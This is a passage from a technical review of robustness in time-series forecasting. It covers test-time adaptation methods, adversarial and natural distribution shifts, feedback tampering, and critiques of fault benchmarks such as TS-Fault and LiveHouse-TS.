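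Built-in structure can remove the ambiguity. If the developer knows that the rule has the form

dx/dt = θ₁x + θ₂x³

then two measurements are enough. A rate of 0.375 at x = 0.5 and of −6 at x = 2 give θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, and the formula then predicts the attractor at −1 without any negative data. Göring and colleagues prove that a method of this kind, called SINDy, can usually recover the whole system from a single path if its list of candidate terms contains the right ones. When they left the cubic term out of the list for the Duffing system, the fitted rule was correct only locally. Adding every conceivable term is no solution, because too many candidates bring the ambiguity back.

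### Forecasting across a tipping point

A system can also start behaving differently because an outside condition changes. At a tipping point, a small change in a control parameter, such as the inflow of a chemical, turns a steady state into an oscillation or chaos. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from one side of such a point and used them to predict the behaviour on the other side without further training.

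Their models learn from many versions of a system with different values of the control parameter. Each version j has its own small feature l(j), which determines the network's parameters:

θ(j) = θ₀ + l(j) · θ₁

All versions share θ₀ and θ₁. To predict an unseen setting, the researchers fit a formula to the learned features and extend it to the new value of the control parameter.

Trede and colleagues give two reasons why earlier models of this type failed. In most physical systems, a control parameter affects only a few terms of the equations, but in these models the feature could affect every parameter. Small spurious effects then grew as the feature moved beyond its training range. The remedy is a penalty that keeps most entries of θ₁ at or near zero.

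The other problem is that a single feature controlled both where the system's resting points lie and how quickly nearby states move towards or away from them. In real systems, these two properties can change at different rates as a parameter varies. In the Lorenz equations, a standard model of atmospheric convection, one grows in proportion to the control parameter and the other roughly with its square root. The researchers therefore use two features, one for parameters that only shift the resting points and the other for all remaining parameters.

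They tested the penalty on the Lorenz equations, which become chaotic when the control parameter reaches about 24.74. The training data covered only settings at which the system comes to rest. The model with the penalty reproduced the chaotic behaviour well beyond 24.74, but the model without it failed at the transition. They tested the split features on the Selkov oscillator, a model of a chemical reaction. After training on steady states alone, the best models with split features predicted both the start of the oscillations and the later return to a steady state. Adding a second feature without assigning it a separate role did not have the same effect.

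These results do not contradict the 2024 theorem, because the models have built-in structure and learn from several settings of the control parameter. The main tests also use new settings of that parameter rather than an unseen basin of the same system. The method assumes that the control parameter enters the equations simply and affects few terms. This is plausible for many physical systems but harder to justify for electricity demand.

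Networks that predict in fixed time steps are also limited in how far they can extrapolate. If dx/dt = px and each step lasts 0.1, x is actually multiplied by exp(0.1p) at each step, while a model that is linear in p might multiply it by 1 + 0.1p. These multipliers are 1.105 and 1.1 at p = 1, but 1.65 and 1.5 at p = 5. Trede and colleagues derive a formula that estimates how far such a model can extrapolate before this error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

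### Learning from outcomes as they arrive

Test-time adaptation updates part of a deployed model using the data it receives. Image classifiers usually have to adapt without correct labels, but in forecasting the true values eventually become available. Most adaptation methods for forecasting keep the original model fixed and train small correction modules around it.

TAFAS, introduced in 2025, places one module before the forecaster and another after it. It learns from older forecasts whose whole horizon has passed and from recent forecasts for which only the first few actual values are known. After each update, it revises the recent forecasts for the time steps still to come.

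*Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues, 2025) introduces PETSA, which uses the same feedback with much smaller modules. For 720-step forecasts on ETTh1, it trains 33.6 times fewer parameters than TAFAS. Its loss function also limits the influence of outliers and compares the frequencies in the forecast with those in the outcome. In tests with six forecasters on six datasets, PETSA had the lowest or joint lowest error 127 times and TAFAS 88 times, but many differences were in the third decimal place.

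COSA, from 2026, corrects only the forecaster's output and uses a summary of recent outcomes to do so.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, question the benefit of learning from partial outcomes, which arrive before the forecast period ends. Suppose a forecaster predicts the next four days at midnight on Monday. By midnight on Tuesday, TAFAS can use the first 24 hourly outcomes to revise the forecast for the other three days. But an operator could also rerun the original forecaster with those 24 readings in its context window. The researchers found that these new forecasts were generally more accurate than the revised ones.

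They raise a different concern about COSA. By their account, it updates its module on all the outcomes of one batch of forecasts before it moves on to the next. With a 96-hour horizon and batches of 25 hourly forecasts, those outcomes would include 95 of the 96 hours covered by the first forecast of the next batch. In real use, most of those outcomes would not yet be known.

Wang and colleagues therefore compared methods using only forecasts whose full horizon had passed. They included their own method, FAC, which corrects individual frequencies, but left out COSA because it would have needed substantial changes. The table shows the change in MSE relative to the unadapted iTransformer.

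| Dataset and horizon | TAFAS | PETSA | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 | −1.4% | −2.0% | −1.8% |
| ETTh1, 720 | −3.6% | −3.5% | −4.6% |
| ETTh2, 96 | −0.8% | −1.5% | −3.1% |
| ETTh2, 720 | −7.1% | −5.0% | −6.5% |
| ETTm1, 96 | −3.7% | −3.2% | −9.5% |
| Exchange rates, 336 | −4.5% | −1.6% | −5.5% |

All three methods helped, but mostly by a few percent. Without partial outcomes, TAFAS's error on ETTh1 changed by at most 2.5%. However, the wait for full outcomes can be long. With daily exchange rates and a horizon of 720 days, the test data would have ended before the full outcomes for any batch of forecasts were known.

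### Real change, noise and tampering

A forecaster that adapts quickly follows real changes sooner but also follows more noise. Suppose a module adds a correction b to each forecast and updates it after every outcome:

b ← b + η(e − b)

Here e is the error of the uncorrected forecast, and η sets the speed of adaptation. If the original forecaster is unbiased and its errors are independent, this correction is useless and raises the MSE by a fraction η/(2 − η), which is 5% for η = 0.1 and 33% for η = 0.5. But if demand permanently rises by 100 MW, the module with η = 0.1 needs 22 updates to correct 90% of the error, while the one with η = 0.5 needs four.

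The same rule responds to false outcomes. If an intruder adds 100 MW to the demand readings used as feedback for ten hours, the slow module shifts its forecasts by 65 MW and the fast one by almost the full 100 MW. Because this attack changes the model itself, its effect lasts until later outcomes correct it, whereas an ordinary attack on the context window stops working once the altered readings have left it. PETSA's limit on outliers would reduce the damage from a single extreme reading, but probably not from a modest false increase that continues for hours.

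Late feedback makes it harder to choose how fast to update a model, because frequent updates can fit it to conditions that have already passed. Huang and colleagues designed OMPB for this problem. It keeps the forecaster fixed and trains a small correction, which a gate can shrink almost to zero. It also penalises corrections when several sampled versions disagree more, or less, on recent windows than on the original data. Measuring this disagreement requires only inputs, so it can be done before outcomes arrive.

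Huang and colleagues compared OMPB with three other methods. SOLID updates the prediction layer when it detects a change of context, OneNet adjusts the weights of an ensemble, and PROCEED adapts the model using an estimate of the drift. The forecasters they tested were a convolutional network (TCN), the transformer Autoformer, and GPT4TS, which builds on a language model. In one test, they trained on data from one power transformer and forecast 96 hours ahead for a different one. In the other, they trained on flu data from before the pandemic and forecast 48 weeks ahead from 2021 onwards. The table shows the MSE for TCN and GPT4TS.

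| Test | Forecaster | No adaptation | SOLID | OneNet | PROCEED | OMPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New transformer | TCN | 8.91 | 1.44 | 1.96 | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| New transformer | GPT4TS | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.89 | 0.74 |
| Flu after 2020 | TCN | 11.6 | 32.4 | 115.2 | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| Flu after 2020 | GPT4TS | 4.2 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 10.7 | 2.6 |

Every adaptation method greatly reduced the TCN's error on the new transformer, where its original forecasts were very poor. The three existing methods all made GPT4TS less accurate in both tests. Adaptation could also reduce accuracy without a deliberate shift. On later data from the original transformer, PROCEED raised GPT4TS's 96-hour error from 0.42 to 0.88.

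Updating more of the model increased the error. When Huang and colleagues let OMPB also change the TCN's last layer, the error on the new transformer rose from 0.59 to 0.88. On the flu data, the same change raised the error of GPT4TS from 2.6 to 6.9.

OMPB's results may be too favourable. The main tests assume that feedback arrives after one step, but the full outcome of a 96-hour forecast is not known for four days. If the one-step delay applies to the full outcome, the module would have learned from most of each outcome before forecasting it, because successive hourly forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values. This could explain why OMPB also roughly halved the TCN's error on the original transformer, where there was little to adapt to.

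Without observed outcomes, a forecaster has to adapt using indirect signals, such as whether its forecasts stay stable when the input changes slightly. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, tested this on the daily direction of financial prices. For QQQ, a fund that tracks American technology shares, updating the network's normalisation parameters lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 46.3%, while refreshing only its stored means and variances raised it to 52.5%. These accuracies are so close to chance that they are weak evidence for either method, but they show that adaptation can make forecasts worse.

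### The failed weekend repair

The traffic audit by Bishi and colleagues includes a pre-registered test of adaptation without outcomes. The researchers first predicted that an adapter for Chronos-2 would reduce the loss of accuracy by at least 10% on two of the three types of shift. They then found that the unadapted model lost no accuracy in most settings, so before training any adapter they narrowed the prediction to San Diego weekends, where the model had become much less accurate.

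The adapter added a small set of fast-changing parameters to Chronos-2 and updated them with one gradient step on each context window. The parameters' starting values came from training on weekdays. The adapter reduced the forecast loss by 13.1% on weekday validation data. On weekends, it raised the loss by 8.3% and the MAE from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles, with higher error at every step of the horizon.

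A likely reason is that the adapter had learned how to improve weekday forecasts. It had no weekend outcomes to learn from and, on Saturday mornings, little weekend traffic. The test does not show whether a method that learns from outcomes, such as TAFAS, would have done better. Because these forecasts cover only three hours, such a method could learn from Saturday morning's outcomes by the afternoon, but it would have to unlearn the weekend pattern on Monday.

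Bishi and colleagues also trained Graph WaveNet, their neural network for traffic, on weekdays with instance normalisation. This narrowed the gap between its weekday and weekend errors from 43% to 26%, but made its weekend forecasts worse, with an error of 27.9 vehicles compared with 24.7 for the usual normalisation.

A simple rule worked better than any of these repairs. Weekends are known in advance, so a timestamp router can use a different forecaster for each type of day. The router used whichever of three forecasters did best on validation data for that type of day, which was Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. Its weekend MAE was 21.6 vehicles, compared with 23.8 for TimesFM and 26.1 for Chronos-2.

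The router needs labelled data from both conditions and a calendar that identifies them, so it could not have prepared an operator for a first lockdown. It was also less accurate on weekends than Graph WaveNet trained on all days, which had a weekend MAE of 16.2.

### Does adversarial training help with natural shifts?

Forecasting research offers very little evidence on this question. The adversarial training studies described earlier compared errors on clean and attacked data, but did not test the trained forecasters on a new season, region or traffic regime. Jiao and colleagues found that training against one attack on vehicle paths gave some protection against others, but the other attacks were also deliberate changes to one vehicle's past path.

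Theory suggests that whether a forecaster can be prepared for an unseen shift depends on the kind of shift. Adversarial training changes the input but keeps the true future fixed, which suits sensor faults but not real changes in demand. If a fault stays within the perturbation budget, the average error under that fault cannot exceed the worst-case error for that budget.

In the toy demand model, the ordinary forecaster multiplies the last departure from the usual load by 0.9, and the most robust one for ε = 1 multiplies it by 0.7. The table shows their mean squared errors when demand really changes and there is no attack.

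| Condition | Weight 0.9 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Cold spell, last departure is 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Departures fade faster (0.5 per hour) | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| Departures fade more slowly (0.97 per hour) | 1.08 | 2.23 |

The robust forecaster does worse in the cold spell, a covariate shift, because it underreacts to a large but real change in its inputs. In the two concept shifts, it does better when recent demand becomes less informative and much worse when recent demand becomes more informative.

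A deep network might still benefit if adversarial training makes it less sensitive to accidental patterns that would not hold after a shift. Researchers could test this by running the comparison suggested earlier, of clean, noisy and attacked training windows, on natural conditions absent from the training data. The San Diego weekends would suit this test, because training only on weekdays is already known to fail there.

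## Are the most accurate forecasters the most fragile?

In a 2026 comparison of 21 forecasters, the models with the lowest error on clean inputs tended to lose the most accuracy when their inputs were faulty. This pattern depends heavily on how the benchmark defines the correct forecast and how it measures robustness. Some design choices lower error on clean inputs and raise it on faulty ones, but several models are both less accurate and more fragile than others.

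### Twenty-one forecasters and four kinds of fault

Zhao and colleagues built the *TS-Fault* benchmark from six standard datasets, four on power transformers and one each on electricity use and weather. The models range from classical formulas to three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, which they used without further training. Each model received 336 past readings and forecast the next 96, once from the clean window and once from a faulted copy. There were four kinds of fault:

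- **Time-warped shock:** a sensor reports a brief spike, burst or offset, and the affected stretch also shifts or stretches in time.
- **Dependency fracture:** several related series seem to react to one event, but with the wrong timing, strength or direction.
- **Regime change with missing data:** from some point in the window, the readings move to a new level, trend, seasonal pattern and volatility, and blocks of readings disappear around the change.
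- **Cascading failure:** one sensor drifts, sticks, saturates or rounds too coarsely, and its error spreads with a delay to related series, which then lose readings too.

Each kind of fault had five severities, with 20 pairs of windows for every dataset and severity. The benchmark places each fault where it is likely to affect the forecast, such as near a peak or a sudden change. The table shows average results for 12 of the models. The robustness ratio is the average of the six datasets' ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the two errors shown.

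| Model | Clean MSE | MSE under faults | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 54.6 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 |
| PatchTST | 0.551 | 86.6 | 263 |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 66.9 | 197 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| TCN | 0.874 | 7.39 | 7.90 |
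| FEDformer | 1.072 | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| Naive (repeats the last value) | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |

The three older designs, two recurrent networks (the LSTM and GRU) and a convolutional one (the TCN), had the lowest ratios, and the three foundation models had the highest.

Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by error on clean data and by robustness, measured as the median percentage rise in error. More accurate models tended to be less robust, with a Spearman correlation of −0.544 between the two rankings (p = 0.011), or −0.509 without the foundation models. The iTransformer model ranked third on clean data and last on robustness.

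Shocks and dependency fractures raised every model's median error by 18% or less and barely changed the models' ranking by error (correlations with the clean-data ranking of 0.93 and 0.95). Under regime changes and cascading failures, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.06, so clean error gave almost no information about which model would be best. Regime changes raised the LSTM's median error by 9% and TimesFM's by 87,000%. Errors rose at least tenfold in 86% of the regime-change settings and 56% of the cascading-failure settings, but never under shocks or dependency fractures.

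### Following a change that did not happen

Every test scores forecasts against the original future values. This is right for a brief sensor fault, but it makes the regime-change test hard to interpret. In the input, the series moves to a new level and trend, while the target continues from the old ones. Zhao and colleagues intend this to test whether a model extrapolates a false regime, but their motivating example is a power grid entering emergency operation, a real change that would continue. The cascading test has a similar problem because the fault is described as altering the true state of downstream equipment, yet the target shows no effect.

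Suppose demand over the last day of the window is D above its usual level, and the forecaster passes on a share w of that jump to its forecast. If the jump is real and lasting with probability q, and false otherwise, the mean squared error it causes is

q(1 − w)²D² + (1 − q)w²D²

This is lowest when w = q, so a forecaster should follow half of the jump if such jumps are real half the time. In the benchmark q is always zero, so the best response is to ignore the jump completely. A forecaster trained on data in which most level changes are real will do badly in this test because it has correctly learned to follow them.

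A constant forecast has a ratio of exactly 1, which is better than any model in the table. The LSTM's score may partly reflect a similar unresponsiveness to its input. On electricity use, its clean MSE was about 0.64, compared with 0.38 for a seasonal naive forecast and 0.10 for TimesFM. The seasonal naive forecast only copies the last cycle, so the LSTM is making poor use of its input window. It may have needed more training, since every trained model had at most ten passes through the data. The benchmark doesn't include a constant forecast, which would show how much of each model's robustness comes from ignoring the input.

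The faults were also very large. The naive forecast moves exactly as far as the last reading does, so its error shows the size of the change. Its MSE rose by 128 on average, nearly all of it from regime changes and cascading failures, which make up half the tests. If the data are standardised, as clean errors around 1 suggest, the last reading in those tests moved by a root mean square of about √(2 × 128), or 16 standard deviations, though the worst cases dominate that figure. For demand with a mean of 6,000 MW and a standard deviation of 800 MW, that would be a jump of 12,800 MW. Even at the mildest severity, the corresponding figure is nearly five standard deviations. A simple range check would catch many of these faults before they reached the forecaster.

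### How the choice of measure creates the correlation

The robustness ratio makes models with low clean error look less robust. On electricity use, TimesFM's MSE under faults was 25% higher than the naive forecast's (214 against 171), but its ratio was about 25 times as high (2,090 against 85), mainly because the naive forecast's clean error was about 20 times as large. If every model had the same error under faults, ranking them by relative loss would exactly reverse their order on clean data and give a correlation of −1. A negative correlation between clean accuracy and relative robustness is therefore weak evidence that accuracy makes a model fragile.

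The median also hardly reflects how bad the severe failures are. Half of the settings use faults that barely affect any model, and the other half use faults that affect most models enormously, so the median falls near the boundary between the two halves. The naive forecast ranks fourth for robustness although its average ratio is 106, while N-BEATS ranks seventh with a ratio of 55.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a low clean error can inflate the ratios, so they also give absolute figures. The three foundation models had the largest increases in MSE, from 152 to 165, so dividing by a small number does not explain their fragility. However, the absolute figures do not support the general claim that more accurate models are more fragile. When we rank all 21 models by the absolute rise in MSE, the correlation with clean accuracy is +0.04. The four classical methods were among the five least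 accurate models on clean data, yet their errors rose by 118 to 128, more than those of any other model outside the foundation group. N-BEATS was the most accurate model on clean data and had the fourth-lowest error under faults.

The absolute figures support the narrower conclusion that error on clean data is a poor guide to performance under severe, lasting faults. They do not support choosing a less accurate model in the hope that it will be more robust.

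### Normalisation and bounded states

The models' design may explain the results better than their accuracy does. The table below groups all 21 models by how they treat the level of the window. This grouping is an inference and assumes that the benchmark used each model in its usual published form. Zhao and colleagues did not test these features separately.

| Treatment of the window's level | Models | Rise in MSE under faults |
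|---|---|---|
| Bounded internal state | LSTM, GRU | 0.05–0.10 |
| No rescaling by window, no bounded state | TCN, N-BEATS, FEDformer, Autoformer, DLinear | 6.5–66 |
| Rescaled or re-centred by window | TimesNet, Non-stationary Transformer, NLinear, iTransformer, PatchTST, TimeXer, TimeMixer | 53–89 |
| Classical methods that copy or are fitted to the window | Seasonal naive, ARIMA, exponential smoothing, naive | 118–128 |
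| Foundation models that rescale by window | Moirai, TimesFM, Chronos | 152–165 |

An LSTM or GRU keeps each entry of its hidden state between −1 and 1. The forecast is normally a weighted sum of these entries plus a constant, so it stays within a fixed range however extreme the input. This would explain why the two networks' errors hardly changed between the mildest and the most severe faults, while TimesFM's became 28 times as large. The same limit would prevent the two networks from following a real rise in demand far beyond the training range.

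Instance normalisation has the opposite effect, because it makes the forecast follow any shift in the window's level, real or false. Classical methods have no normalisation layer, but they also take their level from the window, and they were just as fragile. This suggests that following the window's level makes a forecaster fragile, however it does so.

Normalisation does not fully explain the increases in error, because DLinear does not normalise its windows and its error still rose by more than that of two models that do. DLinear's linear formula has no upper limit, so its output grows in proportion to the fault. The foundation models' errors rose by more than the naive forecast's, which suggests that they extended the false change beyond the last reading. Zhao and colleagues propose that these models rely on patterns learned in pretraining, such as regular cycles, and amplify the error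 when a fault disrupts those patterns. Their experiments do not separate this effect from that of normalisation.

### The same forecaster with and without normalisation

A fairer test changes one feature of a model and keeps the rest the same. Windmann and colleagues did this in their benchmark of sensor faults by adding RevIN to four kinds of forecaster. Their faults were much milder than those in *TS-Fault*. For example, drift reached at most 0.75 standard deviations, and most faults affected no more than half of the series. The table shows the average change in MSE from adding RevIN. The last column uses the worst of eight faults for each model.

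| Dataset | Change in clean MSE | Change in MSE under the worst fault |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality in Beijing | +0.005 | +0.025 |
| Wind turbine output | −0.001 | +0.037 |
| Power transformer (ETTh1) | −0.045 | +0.010 |
| Road traffic | −0.063 | +0.071 |

RevIN raised the error under faults on all four datasets, and did so again when Windmann and colleagues repeated the training with two other random seeds. On the last two datasets it also lowered clean error, so there this single design choice traded robustness for accuracy. The trade can still be worthwhile, because on these figures RevIN lowers the overall error unless the worst fault affects more than about 47% of windows on road traffic, or about 82% on ETTh1.

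The same benchmark is more favourable to recurrent networks than the electricity results above. On air quality, the GRU had the lowest error both on clean data and under faults. On wind power, two models were slightly more accurate on clean data, but the GRU was again best under faults. On ETTh1, it had the lowest ratio, but its clean MSE was 0.664, against 0.431 for the best model. Both accurate and inaccurate models can therefore have low ratios.

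Chronos-2 does not fit a simple rule either. Its ratio was the highest on ETTh1 and road traffic, although other models had lower clean errors. On air quality and wind power its ratio was the second lowest, but it was no more accurate there than a forecast that repeats the last value.

Adversarial training also had mixed effects in this benchmark. Training against PGD lowered the ratio on air quality and wind power, where errors in the values of readings did the most damage. On road traffic, where missing or stuck readings mattered more, it lowered both clean error and error under faults, but the ratio rose because clean error fell proportionally more. A developer who looked only at the ratio would have rejected this improvement.

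### Stability in live forecasts

Simulated faults may not resemble the changes that forecasters face in use. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight foundation models and four classical methods on live data, such as river flow, air quality and the price of bitcoin. Each model had to forecast values that did not yet exist. The main results cover ten datasets over about a month in 2026.

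Chronos-2 leads three established benchmarks that use fixed historical data, followed by two other foundation models, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. In the live results, the models ranked differently on stability, which Wen and colleagues define as the standard deviation of a model's error over time. Moirai-2.0 was the most stable, with an average rank of 2.4 among the 12 methods. TimesFM-2.5 averaged 5.3 and Chronos-2 averaged 6.9, placing them fifth and seventh of the eight foundation models. Wen and colleagues conclude that strong results on fixed data do not guarantee robustness in use.

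This stability measure does not isolate sensitivity to change. A model with a large but constant error scores as perfectly stable, while an accurate model may look unstable after one day of unusually large errors. The less accurate methods were not generally more stable either. All four classical methods had worse stability ranks than seven of the eight foundation models.

There is also evidence that the models were not all scored on the same forecasts. The benchmark scores each model only on forecasts made after it joined. For temperature at San Francisco airport, the stability figure was between 25.7 and 27.4 for Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and all four classical methods, but between 0.7 and 3.9 for the other five models. Methods as different as Chronos-2 and a seasonal naive forecast are unlikely to agree so closely unless the same few extreme cases dominated their scores. The other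 five models were probably not scored on those cases.

The scores for probabilistic forecasts raise a similar doubt. On bitcoin, Chronos-2 had a lower root mean squared error than Moirai-2.0 (484 against 569 dollars), but its continuous ranked probability score was 14 times as high. A gap that large suggests that the two scores were calculated from different forecasts or on different scales.

Wen and colleagues also rank the models by comparing each pair only on forecasts that both completed. In that ranking, Chronos-2 came first both overall and for probabilistic forecasts. Moirai-2.0 came third for probabilistic forecasts, and TimesFM-2.5 had the best squared error. They did not recalculate stability in this way. The apparent reversal between fixed and live tests may therefore come mostly from comparing models on different sets of forecasts.

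### Longer windows and larger models

Zhang and colleagues attacked six foundation models and found that longer context windows lowered error on clean data but made attacks more harmful. When PGD could alter half of the readings, extending the window from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under attack more than sevenfold.

Part of this increase comes from the larger attack budget. The attacker could alter 256 of 512 readings rather than 64 of 128, so it could make four times as many changes of about the same size. If a linear forecaster gave similar weights to all the readings, the largest possible shift in the forecast would also grow fourfold. The actual increase was more than sevenfold, which suggests that the models were also more sensitive, but a test with a fixed number of altered readings would measure this more directly.

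A longer window can make a forecaster both more accurate and more robust. Suppose demand at a given hour each week equals a fixed level plus independent noise with variance 1. Copying last week's value has a clean MSE of 2, while averaging the last four weeks has a clean MSE of 1.25. If an attacker can change every reading by up to 1, either forecast can move by at most 1, because the weights add up to 1 in both cases. By the formula for linear forecasters in the earlier section, the worst-case error is 5.3 for copying and 4.0 for averaging.

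Zhang and colleagues also found that larger versions of a model were usually more vulnerable to PGD. They suggest that extra parameters give an attacker more directions to exploit. The exception was TimesFM, whose 200-million-parameter version was more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter version. They think this is probably because the larger version was less accurate on clean data, which lowers its relative loss. If so, differences in clean accuracy could also have affected the comparisons within other model families, each of which had only two or three sizes.

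Model size had no consistent effect on robustness under query-only attacks. These attacks are usually weaker than PGD, so they may not have exposed weaknesses that PGD did. Still, the result gives operators no reason to prefer a smaller model when attackers cannot obtain the model's parameters.

### A pattern among models or a limit on every model?

A correlation among existing models describes the designs people have built so far. It would restrict future designs only if lower clean error unavoidably meant higher error under faults, and the published comparisons contain clear counterexamples.

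*TS-Fault* compares the average errors of 21 models on clean and faulty inputs. N-BEATS and the GRU are the only two that no other model beats on both. TimesFM, for example, has a higher error than N-BEATS on both. The GRU's clean error is 51% higher than that of N-BEATS, but its error under faults is 96% lower, so choosing between these two involves a trade-off. A range check on the inputs to N-BEATS might remove much of the difference under faults with little effect on clean error, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one.

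In the attack study, some models with similar accuracy also differed greatly in robustness. On electricity data, TimesFM and UniTS had average errors of 27% and 28% of the typical value. PGD raised TimesFM's error by 27 times its clean value and UniTS's by 18%, although both use instance normalisation. TabPFN-TS had the highest clean error on seven of the eight datasets and was the second most fragile model under the query-only attack on all eight.

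Combining several models can reduce error on both clean and faulty data. In tests by Windmann and colleagues, ensembles lowered the average clean error and the average error under the worst fault on all four datasets. The gains were small, at most 0.017 and 0.037 in MSE, respectively.

The linear theory establishes a limit that no linear forecaster can avoid, for a given series and a well-informed attacker. In the toy demand model, the most robust weight lowered worst-case error by 10% and raised clean error by 21%. A trade-off of that size is too small to explain why the same faults raise one model's error by 7% and another's more than 500-fold.

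A stricter limit applies to every forecaster, whatever its design or size, when a real change and a false one produce the same window. Let y₁ be the outcome if the change is real and y₂ the outcome if it is false. The forecaster has to give the same prediction ŷ in both cases, so

|ŷ − y₁| + |ŷ − y₂| ≥ |y₁ − y₂|

If the two outcomes differ by 1,000 MW, the errors in the two cases must add up to at least 1,000 MW. A developer can choose how to split this error between the two cases, but needs outside information, such as a second meter or a maintenance log, to reduce the total.
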